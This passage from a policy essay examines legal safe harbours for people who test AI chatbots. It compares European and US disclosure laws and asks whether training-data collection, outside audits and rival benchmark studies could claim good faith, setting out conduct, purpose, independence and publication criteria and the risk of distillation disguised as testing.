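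Legislators have moved more slowly, and have mostly protected computer security research. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without permission, if they act proportionately and report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. Portugal followed in December 2025, but excludes anyone who seeks an economic advantage beyond normal professional pay. Latvia consulted on a similar amendment until 28 August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. As in the United States, it is doubtful whether a chatbot's harmful answer counts as a vulnerability under such laws.

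British ministers plan to add a statutory defence to the Computer Misuse Act, but *Policy Pulse* reports that it would cover only 300 of the country's 69,600 researchers. In the United States, Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of ten state bills on advanced AI includes a safe harbour for security researchers who use AI tools. One Michigan bill would require developers to plan for cyberattacks carried out with a model's help. A developer could respond by blocking anyone whose requests look like an attack, including many people doing defensive work.

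### Could a company collecting training data claim good faith?

The existing definitions exclude the company in the training project because it is not testing any system for a flaw. Its case is only superficially good, even though it damages nobody's computers, publishes a technical report, and can argue that better training makes a chatbot safer. A safe harbour against the forum's owner would not help, since the company owns the forum. Any complaint would come from the forum's 10 million users, and a company's promise not to sue cannot waive their rights.

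A company might scrape abusive posts from someone else's forum, in breach of the forum's terms, to train a filter that recognises abuse. Because this has a real safety purpose, a loosely worded safe harbour for "responsible safety research" might well cover it. The Justice Department's wording would not, because the company is taking material from the forum without looking for any flaw in it. A safe harbour that protects testing is therefore much less open to this kind of claim than one that protects research in general.

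A rival firm's benchmark study is a more difficult case, because buyers benefit from the comparison but the rival hopes to win customers by it. Suppose a company that sells its own chatbot asks it and the forum company's chatbot the same questions, then publishes both sets of scores. Software companies have long used contracts to prevent such comparisons. Oracle's licences barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s had shown Oracle's database performing poorly.

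The table applies four possible criteria for good faith to the three cases.

| Criterion | Training project | Outside audit | Rival's benchmark study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct: avoids harm, takes only what a test needs, reports dangerous flaws | Fails, since it takes everything and tests nothing | Passes | Passes if the rival limits its questions and reports what it finds |
| Purpose: mainly the safety of the system or its users | Fails, though the company could claim otherwise | Passes | Doubtful, since the rival mainly wants sales |
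| Independence: no commercial interest in the result | Fails | A university passes; a paid consultancy may not | Fails |
| Publication: others can see the results | Passes with its technical report | A university passes; a consultancy's confidential report fails | Passes, though the rival may publish only flattering results |

As a test for legal protection, publication gives the worst results. It would protect the training project but exclude a consultant who privately warns a company about a dangerous flaw, which is often the responsible thing to do. A right to publish is still useful, because it prevents developers from offering protection only to researchers who keep quiet.

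Requiring independence makes sense for vetted researchers, who receive a platform's confidential data. It makes less sense for people who only ask a public chatbot questions, because they learn nothing that a customer could not. It would also exclude competitors, whose staff may be best able to find a serious fault and have a strong incentive to look for one. A purpose test would in principle exclude the right projects, but it relies on researchers' own accounts of their purpose, as it does under the GDPR.

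Conduct is the best basis for distinguishing good-faith research from other testing, and outsiders can check most of it. Its one serious weakness is that it can miss distillation, in which a developer trains its own chatbot on a rival's answers. The developer could collect thousands of answers under the name of a benchmark, and its conduct during the test would not reveal the plan, since a thorough audit also needs thousands of answers. Developers' terms commonly forbid using answers to build competing models, but a safe harbour that waived every term would waive that one too.

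A safe harbour could protect researchers who collect and analyse the answers of the system they are testing, and who share them so that others can check the results, but exclude the use of those answers as training data for any product. The official definitions already have a weaker version of this condition, because the findings must mainly serve the safety of the kind of system tested. The stronger condition would not burden auditors, and a company collecting training data would have no reason to claim good faith. However, a developer might struggle to prove that a rival had broken the condition.

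### Whether wide research exemptions help or hinder safe harbours

A wide exemption for commercial research could make safe harbours easier to win. A company that describes its own product development as research would find it awkward to deny that a consultancy testing the product is doing research too. Government support for developers might also help testers. In September 2026, the Justice Department told a New York court that AI training is fair use (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). If copying millions of articles to build a product is fair, copying a chatbot's answers to check them for danger should be too. But fair use is a defence only to copyright claims, and a developer that objects to a test will usually rely on its contract or close the tester's account.

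The opposite worry is that developers and rightholders will resist any protection for research once they associate the word with commercial data collection. There is limited evidence for this. American publishers raised AI training in their complaint about the text-mining exemption, which protects only academics. Commercial AI can therefore provoke opposition to research rights, but the Copyright Office still intends to renew the exemption. Perlmutter's reason for the 2024 refusal was that section 1201 was not causing the harm, rather than that people were falsely claiming research status.

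Beyond that, both arguments are conjecture. Safe harbours and research exemptions have developed separately, and the texts that define good faith do not refer to scientific research. The EU could adopt the Commission's wide definition of research for the GDPR, or the Council's strict one, without changing any disclosure policy. Security researchers won their protections even though many of them work for profit, which suggests that commercial motives alone do not deter legislators. Nobody seems to have shown that a developer refused a safe harbour because other companies had abused a research exemption, or granted one because its own exemption had widened.

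A general research exception meant to protect testers could also protect commercial AI developers. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences of the same name, proposed in October 2026 that the EU adopt a research exception with no commercial restriction, which neither contracts nor technical locks could override (Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026)). It says it included commercial work to allow public-private partnerships. Such an exception would protect a paid consultancy that copies a chatbot's answers for an audit. It could also protect a developer that bypasses a publisher's paywall and describes its training run as research, so rightholders would have good reason to oppose it. A narrower rule for testing would give the consultancy most of the same protection without protecting the developer.
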